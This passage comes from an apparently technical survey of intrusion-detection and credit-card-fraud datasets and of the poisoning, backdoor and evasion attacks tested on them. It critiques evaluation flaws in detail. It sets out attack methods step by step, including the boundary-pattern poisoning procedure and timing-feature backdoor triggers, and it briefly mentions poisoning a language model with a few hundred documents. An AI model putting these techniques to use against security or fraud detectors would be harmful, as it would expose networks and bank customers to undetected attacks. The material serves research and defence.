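The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) published the original traffic, nine weeks of recordings from a simulated Air Force base with thousands of computers. In *Network Intrusion Datasets*, Goldschmidt and Chudá (2025) count 32 kinds of network attack, or intrusion, in the recordings. The first seven weeks served as training data and the last two as test data. Another team turned the recordings into a table for the 1999 KDD Cup, a data mining contest. Each row describes one connection by 41 features and a label. The table became the standard benchmark for intrusion detection.

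Tavallaee and colleagues found that 78% of the rows in the KDD Cup 99 training set and 75% of those in the test set were exact copies of other rows.

| | KDD Cup 1999 | Without copies | NSL-KDD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training records | 4,898,431 | 1,074,992 | 125,973 |
| Test records | 311,027 | 77,289 | 22,544 |

Most of the copies were intrusions, so removing all the copies cut the number of intrusions in the training set by 93% but the number of normal connections by only 16%. Two flooding attacks, smurf and neptune, which overwhelm a machine with traffic, made up over 71% of the test set. A support vector machine classified only 65% of that test set correctly, largely because it got one very frequent record wrong. Copies would also distort a poisoning budget, because a random label flip in KDD Cup 1999 would usually change one of many identical rows, and the others would outweigh it.

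Even without the duplicate records, the dataset was very easy to classify. Tavallaee and colleagues trained seven common types of classifier on three random samples of 50,000 training records each, producing 21 classifiers. They then graded every record by how many of the 21 classified it correctly. All 21 were right on 98% of the original training records and 87% of the original test records.

To make the data harder, NSL-KDD keeps a smaller share of the larger groups: if a group made up a share *p* of the distinct records, it keeps about 1 − *p* of that group. The records that all 21 classifiers got right were 93.8% of the distinct training records, so it keeps only about 6% of them. It keeps all 407 of the hardest training records. The official files are KDDTrain+ and KDDTest+. A third file, KDDTest−21, omits every test record that all 21 classifiers got right, which leaves 11,850 records.

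Even so, about half of KDDTrain+ and KDDTest+ consists of records that all 21 classifiers got right. Because of the sampling, the mix of records reflects what classifiers found difficult in 2009, not how often each kind of traffic occurs on a network. Intrusions make up 47% of KDDTrain+ and 57% of KDDTest+.

The repair could not fix flaws in the simulation behind the data. Tavallaee and colleagues summarise three objections that John McHugh had raised to the DARPA data. First, nobody had checked that the artificial traffic would cause false alarms at a realistic rate, and its volume did not resemble that of real networks. Second, the recording software may have dropped packets under heavy load, and nobody had checked whether it did. Third, the data had no exact definition of an intrusion, even though activity such as scanning a few machines need not be hostile. The University of New Brunswick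 acknowledges on its website that NSL-KDD still has some of the problems McHugh described.

In the DARPA recordings, certain values of a packet's "time to live" counter appeared only in hostile traffic, so a detector could spot intrusions from an artifact of the simulation. This known flaw did not carry over to the KDD data, because none of its 41 features uses that counter.

### The features and the intrusions

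The features fall into three groups, and an outsider has a different degree of control over each.

| Group | Examples | What an outsider can control |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Duration, protocol, service, bytes sent and received | Most values of a connection that the outsider opens, but the server's reply only indirectly |
| Content | Failed logins, files created, commands run as administrator | Some values directly, others only after breaking in |
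| Traffic | Recent connections to the same machine or service, and the share of them that failed | Only by opening many connections, and other users' traffic also affects the values |

One version of the traffic features covers the past two seconds, and the other covers the past 100 connections to catch scans that probe a network only once a minute.

Denial-of-service intrusions overload a machine, and probing intrusions scan a network for information. Both usually involve many connections in a short time, so they show up in the traffic features. The two small groups, remote-to-local and user-to-root, usually need a single connection, and evidence of them appears in the content features.

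### Which test data to use

According to Tavallaee and colleagues, the training data has 24 types of intrusion and the test data adds 14 new ones. The test set therefore measures how well a detector recognises both familiar and new types. In *Jev-IDS*, Severo, Quincozes and Dias (2026) measured the two separately on 2,000 records sampled from KDDTest+. A random forest trained on all of KDDTrain+ detected 76% of the familiar types of intrusion but only 26% of the new ones.

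Many researchers instead split the training file at random and test on the part they held back. Almost every type of intrusion in the test part then also appears in the training part, which makes the test easier. In *Predicting the Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks in Blockchain-Enabled Supply Chain Networks* (Butt, Hussien and colleagues, 2023), an unpoisoned neural network classified 99.4% of held-back training records correctly, but only 86.6% of a separate test set.

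The choice of test set also limits how much harm a poisoning attack can appear to do. If an attack makes the victim model label every connection normal, the model's accuracy equals the share of normal connections, which is 53% on a random part of KDDTrain+ and 43% on KDDTest+. A model that starts at 99% on the random part therefore loses 46 points, while one that starts at 77% on KDDTest+ loses only 34, although neither model detects any intrusions after the attack. The drop would usually be smaller still on KDDTest−21, because it omits the records that clean models classify most reliably.

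If the attack instead makes the model label everything an intrusion, accuracy on KDDTest+ can't fall below 57%. Reporting the detection rate (recall on intrusions) and the false alarm rate separately avoids the problem.

### The boundary-pattern attack

*BEBP* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2018) presents a poisoning attack on detectors that retrain on new traffic. The attacker knows the training data and can see how the current model labels any record. The attacker can't change existing records or labels, but can add new records before each retraining. Li and colleagues call this a black-box attack, though it would be grey-box under a definition that counts knowledge of the training data.

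The attacker adds records that the model only just classifies as normal. When the model trains on these records, its boundary moves towards the intrusions, and the attacker can then add records slightly closer to them.

1. Take the training records labelled normal and draw random batches from them.
2. In each batch, find the records on the outer edge and the direction that leads straight out of the batch.
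3. Move a copy of each edge record outwards in steps of length λ for as long as the model labels it normal.
4. When the model labels the copy an intrusion, take the last step back and cut λ to a third.
5. Keep the positions that are still on the normal side and within a set distance of the boundary.
6. Add these records to the training set as normal traffic and retrain the model.

With *n* for the outward direction, steps 3 and 4 are

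$$x_{i+1} = \begin{cases} x_i + \lambda_i n, \quad \lambda_{i+1} = \lambda_i & \text{if the model labels } x_i \text{ normal} \\ x_i - \lambda_i n, \quad \lambda_{i+1} = \lambda_i/3 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the boundary lies 0.95 from the edge record and λ starts at 0.3, the copy moves to 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2. The last position is past the boundary, so the copy returns to 0.9 and continues in steps of 0.1, then 0.033, and so on. Batches help because the full set of normal records may have few edge points. A record inside the full set can still be on the edge of a small batch, which gives the attacker more starting points.

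Li and colleagues trained six simple models on 6,472 records from KDDTrain+, of which 2,000 were normal. They merged all intrusions into one class and scaled every feature to between 0 and 1. They ran the attack for 15 rounds and repeated the whole experiment ten times. They tested the models on 6,820 other records from KDDTrain+ and on the official test data. The table gives accuracy in percent.

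| Model | KDDTrain+ sample, clean | After 15 rounds | Official test, clean | After 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 88.95 | 61.58 | 77.11 | 51.64 |
| Logistic regression | 85.36 | 73.24 | 77.33 | 55.63 |
| Support vector machine, linear | 95.78 | 68.75 | 76.15 | 51.25 |
| Support vector machine, radial | 95.76 | 60.57 | 77.24 | 51.55 |
| Support vector machine, polynomial | 89.20 | 39.04 | 77.99 | 44.45 |
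| Support vector machine, sigmoid | 95.08 | 52.07 | 78.10 | 46.83 |

Accuracy fell by an average of 32 points on the KDDTrain+ sample and 27 on the harder official test. These losses are not directly comparable, because a model that labels everything normal scores 29% on the sample, where Li and colleagues included many intrusions, and 43% on the official test. Measured against that baseline, the attack did more damage to the linear support vector machine on the official test, where it lost 75% of its lead, compared with 41% on the sample. After 15 rounds, the polynomial version was only about one point above the baseline on the official test.

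The size of the budget is less clear. Li and colleagues set the poisoning ratio to 0.07, which they define once as a share of all training records and once as a share of the normal ones. In the first round, that allows about 453 or 140 poison records. If the same limit applies in every round and grows with the training set, the total after 15 rounds can reach

$$6{,}472 \times (1.07^{15} - 1) \approx 11{,}400 \quad \text{or} \quad 2{,}000 \times (1.07^{15} - 1) \approx 3{,}500$$

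records. Poison would then make up as much as 64% or 35% of the final training set. An attack described as using 7% may therefore have used several times that, and only the cumulative count would settle it.

Results on other datasets suggest that the method does not depend on NSL-KDD. On KDD Cup 1999, the linear support vector machine fell from 92.89% to 66.79% on the official test. On Kyoto 2006+, which Kyoto University recorded from decoy machines and regular servers, it fell from 98.90% to 53.76%. Li and colleagues also attacked a more advanced detector, and their poison lowered its detection rate more than random records that the detector accepted as normal did. *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain* (Alatwi and Morisset, 2021) describes a later boundary-pattern attack that needs less access. The attacker trains a substitute network on artificially multiplied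 records and makes the poison against that network.

### Whether the poisoned records could exist

Unlike images, where almost any grid of pixel values is valid, NSL-KDD records can be changed into rows of numbers that describe no possible connection. The boundary-pattern attack moves a record in a straight line through all its features at once, and the published procedure has no step that restores valid values. A connection could end up with 2.4 failed logins. If the experimenter stores the protocol as separate yes-or-no columns, the connection could also be 60% TCP and 40% UDP, two different ways of sending data.

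Rounding each value can still produce an impossible record, because the features depend on one another. If there were four connections to a machine in the past two seconds, the share that failed can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. A UDP connection can't have the status of a rejected TCP handshake. The traffic features are the hardest to control, because each new connection also changes the values for the connections that follow it. To get a particular value, an attacker has to send a sequence of connections, each of which may also enter the training set.

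Alatwi and Morisset discuss the same difficulty mainly for evasion. IDSGAN, for example, was supposed to preserve the features an intrusion needs to work, such as the timing of a flood, but it altered two of them. Other researchers chose changes that a sender can make. Hydra varies the payload size, the packet rate and whether traffic flows in both directions. FlowMerge combines the features of two real flows so that the result stays plausible.

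Poisoning is less restrictive in one respect, because a poison record does not have to work as an intrusion. The attacker may change its functional features freely as long as somebody could send the resulting traffic. In a backdoor attack, however, the intrusion that carries the trigger after training must still work.

The most reliable approach is to send the poison traffic over a test network, record it and calculate the features with the usual software. This is hardly possible for NSL-KDD, since the simulated base no longer exists. Rebuilding the features from the old recordings is also risky. Goldschmidt and Chudá cite work that found inconsistencies between the DARPA recordings and the KDD features. Researchers can at least check every poison row against a list of rules like those above and report how many rows fail.

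### Flipped labels

Label flipping avoids impossible records because it does not change the features. The attacker must be able to influence the labels, for example through access to the analysts' database.

Butt and colleagues tested it on four models. They name KDD Cup 1999 as their dataset, but they almost certainly used NSL-KDD, because they report 125,973 training records, the size of KDDTrain+, and their accuracy figures are exact fractions of 22,544, the size of KDDTest+. One attack flipped 20% of the labels at random, although elsewhere they give the probability as 0.1. The other flipped the labels of records close to the model's boundary. The table shows accuracy in percent.

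| Model | Clean | Random flips | Flips near the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 85.8 | 87.0 | 54.9 |
| Support vector machine | 84.4 | 84.8 | 56.9 |
| Random forest | 82.5 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 82.9 | 86.2 | 84.0 |

The paper prints the support vector machine's F1 score in the accuracy column, so the clean figure for that model is calculated from its precision and recall.

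In Butt and colleagues' figures, random flips lowered accuracy only for the random forest, although they write that it fell for every model. They also conclude that logistic regression resisted both attacks best and the random forest worst, but under the second attack logistic regression lost 31 points and the forest gained slightly. The support vector machine's 56.9% accuracy is exactly the share of intrusions in KDDTest+, and its recall was 100%, so it labelled every connection an intrusion. Accuracy alone would suggest that the model still partly worked. The paper does not state how many labels the second attack changed, so one can't compare the two attacks at equal budgets.

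XGBoost classified 739 more test connections correctly after the random flips, a larger gain than the choice of test records can explain. The official test data is probably part of the reason. Clean models trained on KDDTrain+ rarely raise false alarms but miss many intrusions, and noisy labels may stop a model from fitting the familiar types too closely. Consistent with this, XGBoost's recall rose from 72% to 78% while its precision stayed at 97%. The boundary-pattern attack also helped at first on the KDDTrain+ sample, where logistic regression improved from 85.36% to 88.22% after five rounds before it deteriorated.

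Severo and colleagues' experiments on unpoisoned data support this. Their random forest reached an F1 score of 0.865 when trained on just 40 connections, eight from each class, but only 0.765 when trained on all of KDDTrain+. The forest trained on the full set ranked connections well, with an AUPRC of 0.963, but at the usual threshold of 50% it missed 37% of the intrusions. A small gain in accuracy after poisoning may therefore only mean that the model's scores have shifted relative to the threshold. Reporting the AUPRC as well would show whether the ranking has improved. Butt and colleagues describe a single run of each attack, and repeated runs would show how much of the gain was due to chance.

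### Detectors that learn only from normal traffic

Some detectors need no examples of intrusions because they learn what normal traffic looks like and flag whatever differs from it. An attacker can poison such a detector by carrying out intrusions while the operator is collecting "normal" data, and doesn't need to change any labels.

Nkashama, Soltani and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems*, tested six neural detectors of this kind. They trained each on normal records mixed with 0%, 5%, 8% or 12% intrusions and averaged the results over 20 runs. They used the two older datasets and CSE-CIC-IDS2018, a more recent simulation of a complex network. The table shows how the F1 score, in percent, changed from 0% to 12% contamination.

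| Detector | KDD Cup 1999 | NSL-KDD | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALAD | 94.7 → 82.6 | 89.4 → 83.7 | 49.5 → 35.0 |
| Autoencoder | 93.8 → 69.9 | 94.1 → 81.1 | 63.0 → 42.0 |
| DAGMM | 93.8 → 40.7 | 86.0 → 77.7 | 41.7 → 15.9 |
| DSEBM | 96.7 → 92.5 | 93.4 → 78.5 | 32.9 → 31.8 |
| DUAD | 96.6 → 88.0 | 91.7 → 91.5 | 67.5 → 43.7 |
| NeuTraLAD | 93.7 → 81.7 | 94.4 → 82.1 | 61.7 → 24.8 |

An autoencoder compresses each record and tries to restore it, and a poorly restored record counts as suspicious. DUAD also sanitises its training data by periodically grouping the records into clusters and keeping only the clusters that look uniform. It lost only 0.2 points on NSL-KDD, which makes it seem almost immune to poisoning, but it lost 24 points on CSE-CIC-IDS2018. Testing on NSL-KDD alone would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the defence.

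The ranking changes in the other direction too. DSEBM lost 15 points on NSL-KDD and only one on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, but its score on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 was already close to what a detector would get by flagging every connection in the test set. That baseline is between 33% and 39%, depending on how many intrusions were set aside for contamination.

The same calculation for NSL-KDD gives between 69% and 75%, because intrusions are so common in the dataset. DAGMM's 77.7% under contamination is therefore close to useless, even though the drop from 86.0% looks modest.

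Three choices by Nkashama and colleagues limit the conclusions that their NSL-KDD results support. They combined the two official files, 148,517 records in total, and split them afresh, so intrusion types meant to appear only in the test data could also appear among the contaminating records. They also used labelled test data to help choose the alarm threshold that gave each detector its best F1 score. An operator whose training data is secretly contaminated could not do that, so the real harm may be greater. On KDD Cup 1999, where intrusions outnumber normal traffic, they swapped the labels, so the detectors learned from intrusions and searched for normal connections.

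In *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks*, Zhang, Cushing and Grosso (2022) proposed a defence that is often relevant to this kind of detector, but they tested it on system calls, the requests that programs make to an operating system, rather than on network traffic. Some of the data came from a public dataset, ADFA-LD, and the rest from two database programs that they ran themselves. The detector was a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around normal records. The most damaging attack added the malicious records that lay furthest outside the boundary. With poison equal to less than 10% of the benign training records, accuracy could fall to 50%, the same as guessing on their balanced test set.

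The defence uses DBSCAN, a method that finds dense clusters. A record is a core point if at least 100 others lie within a distance of 0.3. The defence treats a record as an outlier if it is neither a core point nor within that distance of one, and deletes outliers before training. If it finds more than one cluster, it alerts an expert instead. For one type of attack on ADFA-LD, the defence restored accuracy to 84%, compared with 85% before poisoning.

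The setting suits the data unusually well because ADFA-LD contains only 91 to 125 traces of each attack type used, so malicious traces can barely form their own cluster. The experiments did not include an adaptive attack, in which the attacker would place poison just inside the edge of the normal cluster, much as the boundary-pattern attack does. The results provide little evidence about NSL-KDD, where the normal traffic covers many services and may well form several clusters.

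### Is NSL-KDD still worth using?

Goldschmidt and Chudá reviewed 89 public network traffic datasets and concluded that the DARPA family, including NSL-KDD, is "no longer recommended" for benchmarks. They cite its age, doubts about the validity of the data, simulation artefacts, and intrusions that are less stealthy than real ones. They add that many recent studies still rely on it.

Severo and colleagues (October 2026) accept that NSL-KDD does not resemble current traffic, and they do not offer it as a stand-in for live networks. They defend it as a benchmark for controlled comparison, because many earlier results exist for it and its official split separates familiar from new types of intrusion.

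NSL-KDD's fixed set of files lets researchers compare two poisoning attacks on the same victim model, and the dataset is small enough for many repeated runs. However, DUAD's results show that even the ranking of methods may not carry over to other traffic.

The test set's class balance is another reason for caution. The random forest that Butt and colleagues trained on clean data had a precision of 97% on KDDTest+ and raised false alarms on 2.6% of normal connections. On a network with one intrusion per 100 normal connections, the same error rates would give a precision of about 21%.

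### Poisoning newer traffic

CSE-CIC-IDS2018 contains about 16 million flows (summaries of connections), each with around 80 features, from a simulated network of several hundred machines. It is more modern than NSL-KDD, but Goldschmidt and Chudá list duplicated features, wrongly assembled flows, inconsistent timestamps and wrong labels, and they point to a corrected version. CSE-CIC-IDS2018 also has no official split into training and test sets.

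Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, used it in October 2026 for a backdoor attack on a neural network with five hidden layers. The trigger was a manipulated value in one feature, and the aim was to make the network label intrusions as benign. Their headline result is that poisoning 0.001% of the training data is enough. Averaged over four classes of intrusion, some timing features came close to full success at very small budgets. The figures for brute-force intrusions, which guess passwords, are less extreme:

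| Share of training data poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% |
| 0.002% | 79% |
| 0.005% | 100% |

The percentages look small because the dataset is so large. If 80% of the 16.2 million flows went into training, as the paper's split implies, 0.001% is about 130 flows and 0.005% is about 650. On NSL-KDD, 0.001% of the training set would be a single record, and 650 records would be about 0.5%. These small counts resemble those of Souly and colleagues, who found that a few hundred documents were enough to poison a language model whatever the size of its training set. Spelter and colleagues did not vary the size of the training set, so their experiment can't confirm that the count, rather than the percentage, matters here too.

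The backdoor left accuracy on ordinary traffic at about 97%. Its success rate depended heavily on which feature was used as the trigger. Features that measure the time between packets made stronger triggers than those that measure packets per second. This helps a real attacker, who can delay packets without changing their contents.

A control is especially important here because even a clean detector often changes its classification when one feature changes. Modest changes to four unpoisoned features also made one poisoned model classify about 80% of intrusions as benign. The steep rise from 28% to 100% in the brute-force results suggests that the poison caused most of the success, but the success rate against a clean model would be better evidence.

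Spelter and colleagues also removed the neurons that reacted most to the trigger and retrained the network briefly on clean data. This cut the attack's success rate to between 1% and 3% at four of the five budgets they list. At 0.005%, the smallest budget that had given full success before the defence, the rate was still 26%.

In April 2026, Wulnye, Agyemang and colleagues published a broader comparison, *Robustness Analysis of Machine Learning Models for IoT Intrusion Detection*, using traffic from internet-connected devices such as cameras and industrial sensors. They poisoned three datasets, CICIoT2023, Edge-IIoTset and N-BaIoT, in four ways: flipping labels, adding extreme values, adding artificial outliers and making malicious records imitate benign ones. Label flipping did the most damage, cutting accuracy by up to 40%. Logistic regression and the neural network were affected most,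 and the random forest and boosted trees less.

That pattern matches the results of Butt and colleagues' boundary flips on NSL-KDD and Khan and Abusager's random flips on MNIST, where the forest also lost least. The imitation attack did serious damage only on CICIoT2023, so a test on either of the other two datasets alone would have made it look harmless.

The size of the losses is harder to interpret, because Wulnye and colleagues do not say what share of the data they poisoned. Their CICIoT2023 file also had only 1,048,575 records, while Goldschmidt and Chudá list 46.7 million for the full dataset. An Excel sheet holds exactly 1,048,575 rows below a header row, so a spreadsheet program may have cut the file off. If so, the mix of intrusions depends on the order of the original file. Even the random forest trained on clean data had an F1 score of only 74.24%, despite an accuracy of 99.29%,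 which suggests that it handled some of the rarer classes badly.

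## Testing attacks on fraud detectors: the credit card dataset

Banks retrain their fraud detectors as spending habits and frauds change, so a fraud that goes undetected can end up in the next training set labelled as an honest payment. Unlike NSL-KDD, the credit card dataset records real activity, including real frauds. But the meaning of most of its columns is secret, which makes it hard to judge whether a fraudster could produce a given poisoned record.

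### What the transformation removes

Before releasing the two days of card payments, Worldline and the Université Libre de Bruxelles replaced every original feature except time and amount with the results of a principal component analysis (PCA).

PCA turns a set of columns into new ones, each a weighted sum of the old ones. The first new column uses the weights that make it vary as much as possible from payment to payment. Each later column captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones.

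Suppose there were only two original columns, both measured from their averages. Let *a* be the size of the payment relative to the customer's usual spending, and *b* the number of payments with the same card that day. PCA might give

$$z_1 = 0.8a + 0.6b \qquad z_2 = -0.6a + 0.8b$$

Anyone who knows the weights can undo this, since *a* = 0.8*z*₁ − 0.6*z*₂ and *b* = 0.6*z*₁ + 0.8*z*₂. The publishers kept the weights secret, so nobody else can recover *a* and *b*.

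If an attacker raises *z*₁ by 1 and leaves *z*₂ unchanged, *a* rises by 0.8 and *b* by 0.6 in the original columns, but *b* counts payments and can only change by whole numbers. With 28 components, a change to one column can imply a change to every original feature.

On NSL-KDD, an experimenter can at least check whether the values of an altered record are valid and consistent with one another. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025), a review of 53 studies, also lists features that can't change, such as a date of birth. An experimenter can't check any of these rules on the 28 components in the credit card dataset.

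The file also lacks card numbers. Showalter and Wu (2019), in *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud*, note that payments therefore cannot be linked to a customer, and that two days of history would probably not help much anyway. Real detectors rely heavily on customers' payment histories, for example to detect when spending on a card suddenly rises far above its usual level.

PCA does much less harm to ordinary detection. Kulatilleke (2022), in *Challenges and Complexities in Machine Learning based Credit Card Fraud Detection*, found that it did not significantly degrade classifier performance, provided the number of components was suitable. The dataset is therefore better suited to comparing detectors than to judging whether an attack is realistic.

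The labels can also miss frauds. Kulatilleke distinguishes a model's measured error, which compares its answers with labels assigned by people, from its real error, which compares them with the truth. An unnoticed fraud is labelled honest in both the training and test data, so a model that flags it in testing is marked as raising a false alarm. If 50 such frauds were hidden among the 284,315 payments labelled honest, they would equal about a tenth of the known frauds.

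### Preparing the data

The order of the steps matters more here than on the other three datasets, because most experimenters rebalance the classes.

1. Sort the payments by time. Use the first day for training and validation and the second for testing.
2. Poison the training part only, or the validation part as well if the attacker could have reached it.
3. Calculate any rescaling of time and amount from the training part, and apply it unchanged to the rest.
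4. Oversample or undersample the training part only.
5. Choose the alarm threshold on validation payments with their natural share of fraud.
6. Measure precision, recall and the area under the precision-recall curve on the untouched test payments.

A random split would let the model train on payments made after the ones it has to classify, which no bank can do. Splitting by day avoids this and also means both parts cover the same hours of the day. A test set made of the last 20% of payments would come entirely from the later part of the second day.

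The threshold needs attention because rebalancing inflates the scores. If the training gives fraud and honest payments equal total weight, a well-calibrated model gives a payment with a true fraud probability *p* the score

$$s = \frac{p(1-\pi)}{p(1-\pi) + (1-p)\pi}$$

where π is the natural share of fraud. The score reaches 50% when *p* equals π, or 0.17%. With the usual threshold of 50%, the model would raise an alarm for every payment that is slightly more suspicious than average.

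Accuracy can't replace the measures in step 6, because a model that labels every transaction legitimate already scores 99.83%, and a perfect detector would score only 0.17 points higher.

The small number of frauds also limits how precisely anyone can measure an attack's effect. If the second day has about half of them, a measured recall of 80% is uncertain by about 5 points either way. With the 98 frauds in a stratified 20% test set, the uncertainty is about 8 points. A poisoning attack that lowers recall by 3 points would be hard to tell from chance in a single run.

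The dataset retains the transaction amounts, so an experimenter can also total the value of the frauds a model misses. Showalter and Wu estimated costs on this dataset, assuming that each dollar of undetected fraud costs the company $2.40. They found that F1 was uncorrelated with the savings from their detectors, so a poisoned model could miss the most expensive frauds with little loss of F1.

### Oversampling before the split

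Much published work on this dataset gets step 4 wrong. Hayat and Magnier list flaws in 20 published methods, and they found or suspected that about half of them rebalanced the data before splitting it. One of these methods had a recall of 100%.

The usual tool is SMOTE. From a real fraud *x*ᵢ and a similar one *x*ₖ, it calculates

$$x_{\text{new}} = x_i + \delta\,(x_k - x_i), \qquad 0 \le \delta \le 1$$

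To match the 284,315 legitimate payments, SMOTE has to create 283,823 synthetic frauds, or about 577 for each real one. If the experimenter then puts a random 80% of the records into the training set, each real fraud in the test set will have about 460 synthetic frauds generated from it in the training data. This is data leakage, because information about the test records reaches the model during training. In addition, nearly all the frauds in the test set are synthetic.

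Hayat and Magnier made this mistake on purpose with a very simple neural network. The last column of the table gives what their precision would be at the natural share of fraud, assuming the same recall and false alarm rate.

| Neurons in the hidden layer | Recall | Precision on the balanced test set | Precision at 0.17% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.9% | 97.6% | 7% |
| 4 | 98.3% | 98.0% | 8% |
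| 8 | 98.5% | 98.8% | 12% |
| 16 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 18% |

The simplest version, described as a single output neuron, still reached 94% recall. Its precision looks excellent mainly because half of the test records are frauds, so wrongly flagging 2.3% of the honest records lowers it only slightly. Among real payments, where fraud is much rarer, the same rate would produce about 14 false alarms for each detected fraud.

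Hayat and Magnier did not run the same networks with the steps in the right order, so it is less clear how much of the recall comes from the leak. Another study in their review reports 92% recall for logistic regression with SMOTE, though they suspect that it also rebalanced too early. A single neuron can't memorise much, so leakage may explain less of its 94% recall than they suggest. The rise to 99.9% with more neurons is more suspicious, because a larger network can learn the neighbourhood of each training record.

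### What the leak does to a poisoning test

The distortion depends on when the attack takes place.

Suppose the experimenter flips 1% of all labels at random, applies SMOTE and only then splits the data. After the flips, about 85% of the records labelled "fraud" are legitimate payments, as calculated earlier. SMOTE generates more mislabelled records from them, and the split puts mislabelled records in both the training and test sets. The model is then scored against the attacker's labels, so it does well if it has learned them, and a successful attack looks harmless.

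If the experimenter applies SMOTE first, then splits the data and poisons only the training part, the test labels stay correct, but the training set contains hundreds of correctly labelled synthetic frauds generated from each real test fraud. The poison has to outweigh all of them, much as a targeted attack on CIFAR-10 has to outweigh a near-duplicate of its target in the training set. The attack will probably look weaker than it would be against a bank's detector.

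Backdoors are affected even when the split comes first. Suppose the trigger is a fixed value *v* in one column, and the attacker labels the triggered payments "fraud". When SMOTE combines two of them, the new record has the value

$$v + \delta\,(v - v) = v$$

so it carries the full trigger. SMOTE makes more poison for the attacker at no cost. A mixture of a triggered record and an ordinary fraud has only part of the trigger, which may teach the model to react to weaker versions of it.

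A thief would prefer a trigger that makes the detector classify frauds as honest, so the triggered training records are labelled honest and belong to the large class. Undersampling discards most of that class. If the training set has 394 frauds and the victim keeps an equal number of honest payments, only about 4 of 2,278 triggered records remain. The attack would seem to fail at a 1% budget, even though the model was trained on almost none of the poison. Papers should therefore report both the budget before resampling and the number of poisoned records that remain afterwards.

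### Poisoning attacks on these payments

Published poisoning tests on the credit card fraud dataset seem to be rare. Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) write in *CatBack* that only a few studies have considered backdoor attacks on tabular data. They ran their own attacks on five datasets, including this one.

Their attacker can read and change the whole training set, labels included. The method first trains a model and then searches for a single list of changes, δ, to add to any record:

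$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[-\log f_t(\hat{x}_i) + \beta\,\|\hat{x}_i - m\|_1 + \lambda\,\|\hat{x}_i - m\|_2^2\Big], \qquad \hat{x}_i = \text{clip}(x_i + \delta)$$

Here *f*ₜ is the model's confidence in the attacker's class *t*, and *m* lists the most common value of each column. The first term makes the change effective, and the other two keep the altered record close to common values. Clipping keeps each column between its lowest and highest values in the data. The attacker adds δ to a random 1% to 10% of the records and relabels them as class *t*.

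*Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (2023) uses a simpler trigger, which sets one, two or three features to chosen values. A column's most common value is a good choice because it doesn't stand out. This choice works less well for the components in the credit card dataset because few exact values recur.

Tajalli and colleagues tested XGBoost and three neural networks designed for tabular data (FT-Transformer, SAINT and TabNet). They treated XGBoost as a black box, so they used TabNet to generate the poisoned data for it. The table shows their results on the credit card dataset with a 1% poisoning budget.

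| Model | Accuracy before poisoning | Success, class "honest" | Success, class "fraud" |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-Transformer | 99.95% | 99.86% | 99.99% |
| SAINT | 99.94% | 99.87% | 99.90% |
| TabNet | 99.87% | 99.98% | 99.71% |
| XGBoost | 99.95% | 99.87% | 99.93% |

The figures for "honest" are almost worthless as evidence. A rate of 99.86% can't come from a single test on frauds alone, because one failure among 492 frauds would lower the rate to 99.80%. The count must have included honest payments, which a model usually labels honest without any trigger. An unpoisoned detector with 99.95% accuracy labels between 99.78% and 99.88% of all payments honest, depending on how its errors divide between missed frauds and false alarms. Three of the four results fall inside that range.

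The attack seems to work better on TabNet, where it reached 100% success at a 5% budget. Accuracy on clean payments in that run was 99.83%. A model that never reports fraud would get exactly the same two scores, so the detector may have stopped working altogether. Recall on clean frauds would show whether it had, but Tajalli and colleagues report only accuracy and attack success.

The results with "fraud" as the target label are much stronger evidence that the trigger works, since a clean model would flag very few honest payments. But the trigger clearly causes false alarms there, which could help someone who wants to disrupt a bank or block a rival's customers, but not a thief. The poisoning budget is also large, since at 1%, poisoned records outnumber real frauds by almost six to one.

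The table gives a clean accuracy of 96.93% for TabNet at a 2% budget, but the text states that accuracy stayed close to its original level throughout. The figure may be a misprint for 99.93%. If it is correct, the model's precision can't have been above about 5%.

The dataset also does not separate strong attacks from weak ones. At a 2% budget, a simple competing attack that puts random valid values into a few columns succeeded in at least 99.90% of cases on all four models, while *CatBack* succeeded in 95.15% to 99.98%. *CatBack*'s main innovation, a way to include categories such as occupation in the trigger, is not used here because the dataset has no such columns. The attack also changes the hidden components directly, so nobody knows whether a real payment could carry the trigger.

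### Evasion studies on the same data

Attacks on an already trained detector differ from poisoning, but the hidden columns cause the same problem for them. *Foe for Fraud*, mentioned earlier, studies this kind of attack. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) describes another example, in which a program learns by trial and error how to get fraudulent payments accepted, with a reward of 1 for each accepted payment and 0 for each rejected one. The attack does not poison the detector, because the detector never retrains.

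Lunghi and colleagues divide features into those the fraudster controls, those the fraudster knows but can't change, and those the fraudster can't see. They had to assign the credit card dataset's columns to these groups at random. They also used a synthetic generator with named features, which let them give the fraudster control of only the payment's own features and hide the histories of the customer and the payment terminal. They balanced both datasets. The table compares their method with the best of several simple ways to imitate honest payments.

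| Data and detector | Attacker controls | Accepted over 4,000 frauds | Best imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card data, random forest | All columns | 91% | 99% |
| Credit card data, random forest | A random quarter | 64% | 34% |
| Credit card data, neural network | A random quarter | 96% | 26% |
| Generator, random forest | The payment's own features | 28% | 26% |
| Generator, neural network | The payment's own features | 97% | 33% |

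On the generator's data, the random forest accepted 28% of the attacker's frauds, not much more than the 18% of ordinary frauds it missed. When the attacker could change a random quarter of the credit card dataset's hidden columns, it did more than twice as well against the same kind of detector. Some components in that quarter probably depend partly on customer history, which a real fraudster couldn't change, though the datasets also differ in other ways. Choosing the attacker's columns at random may therefore make random forests look easier to fool than they are.

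### Poisoning a bank that assigns its own labels

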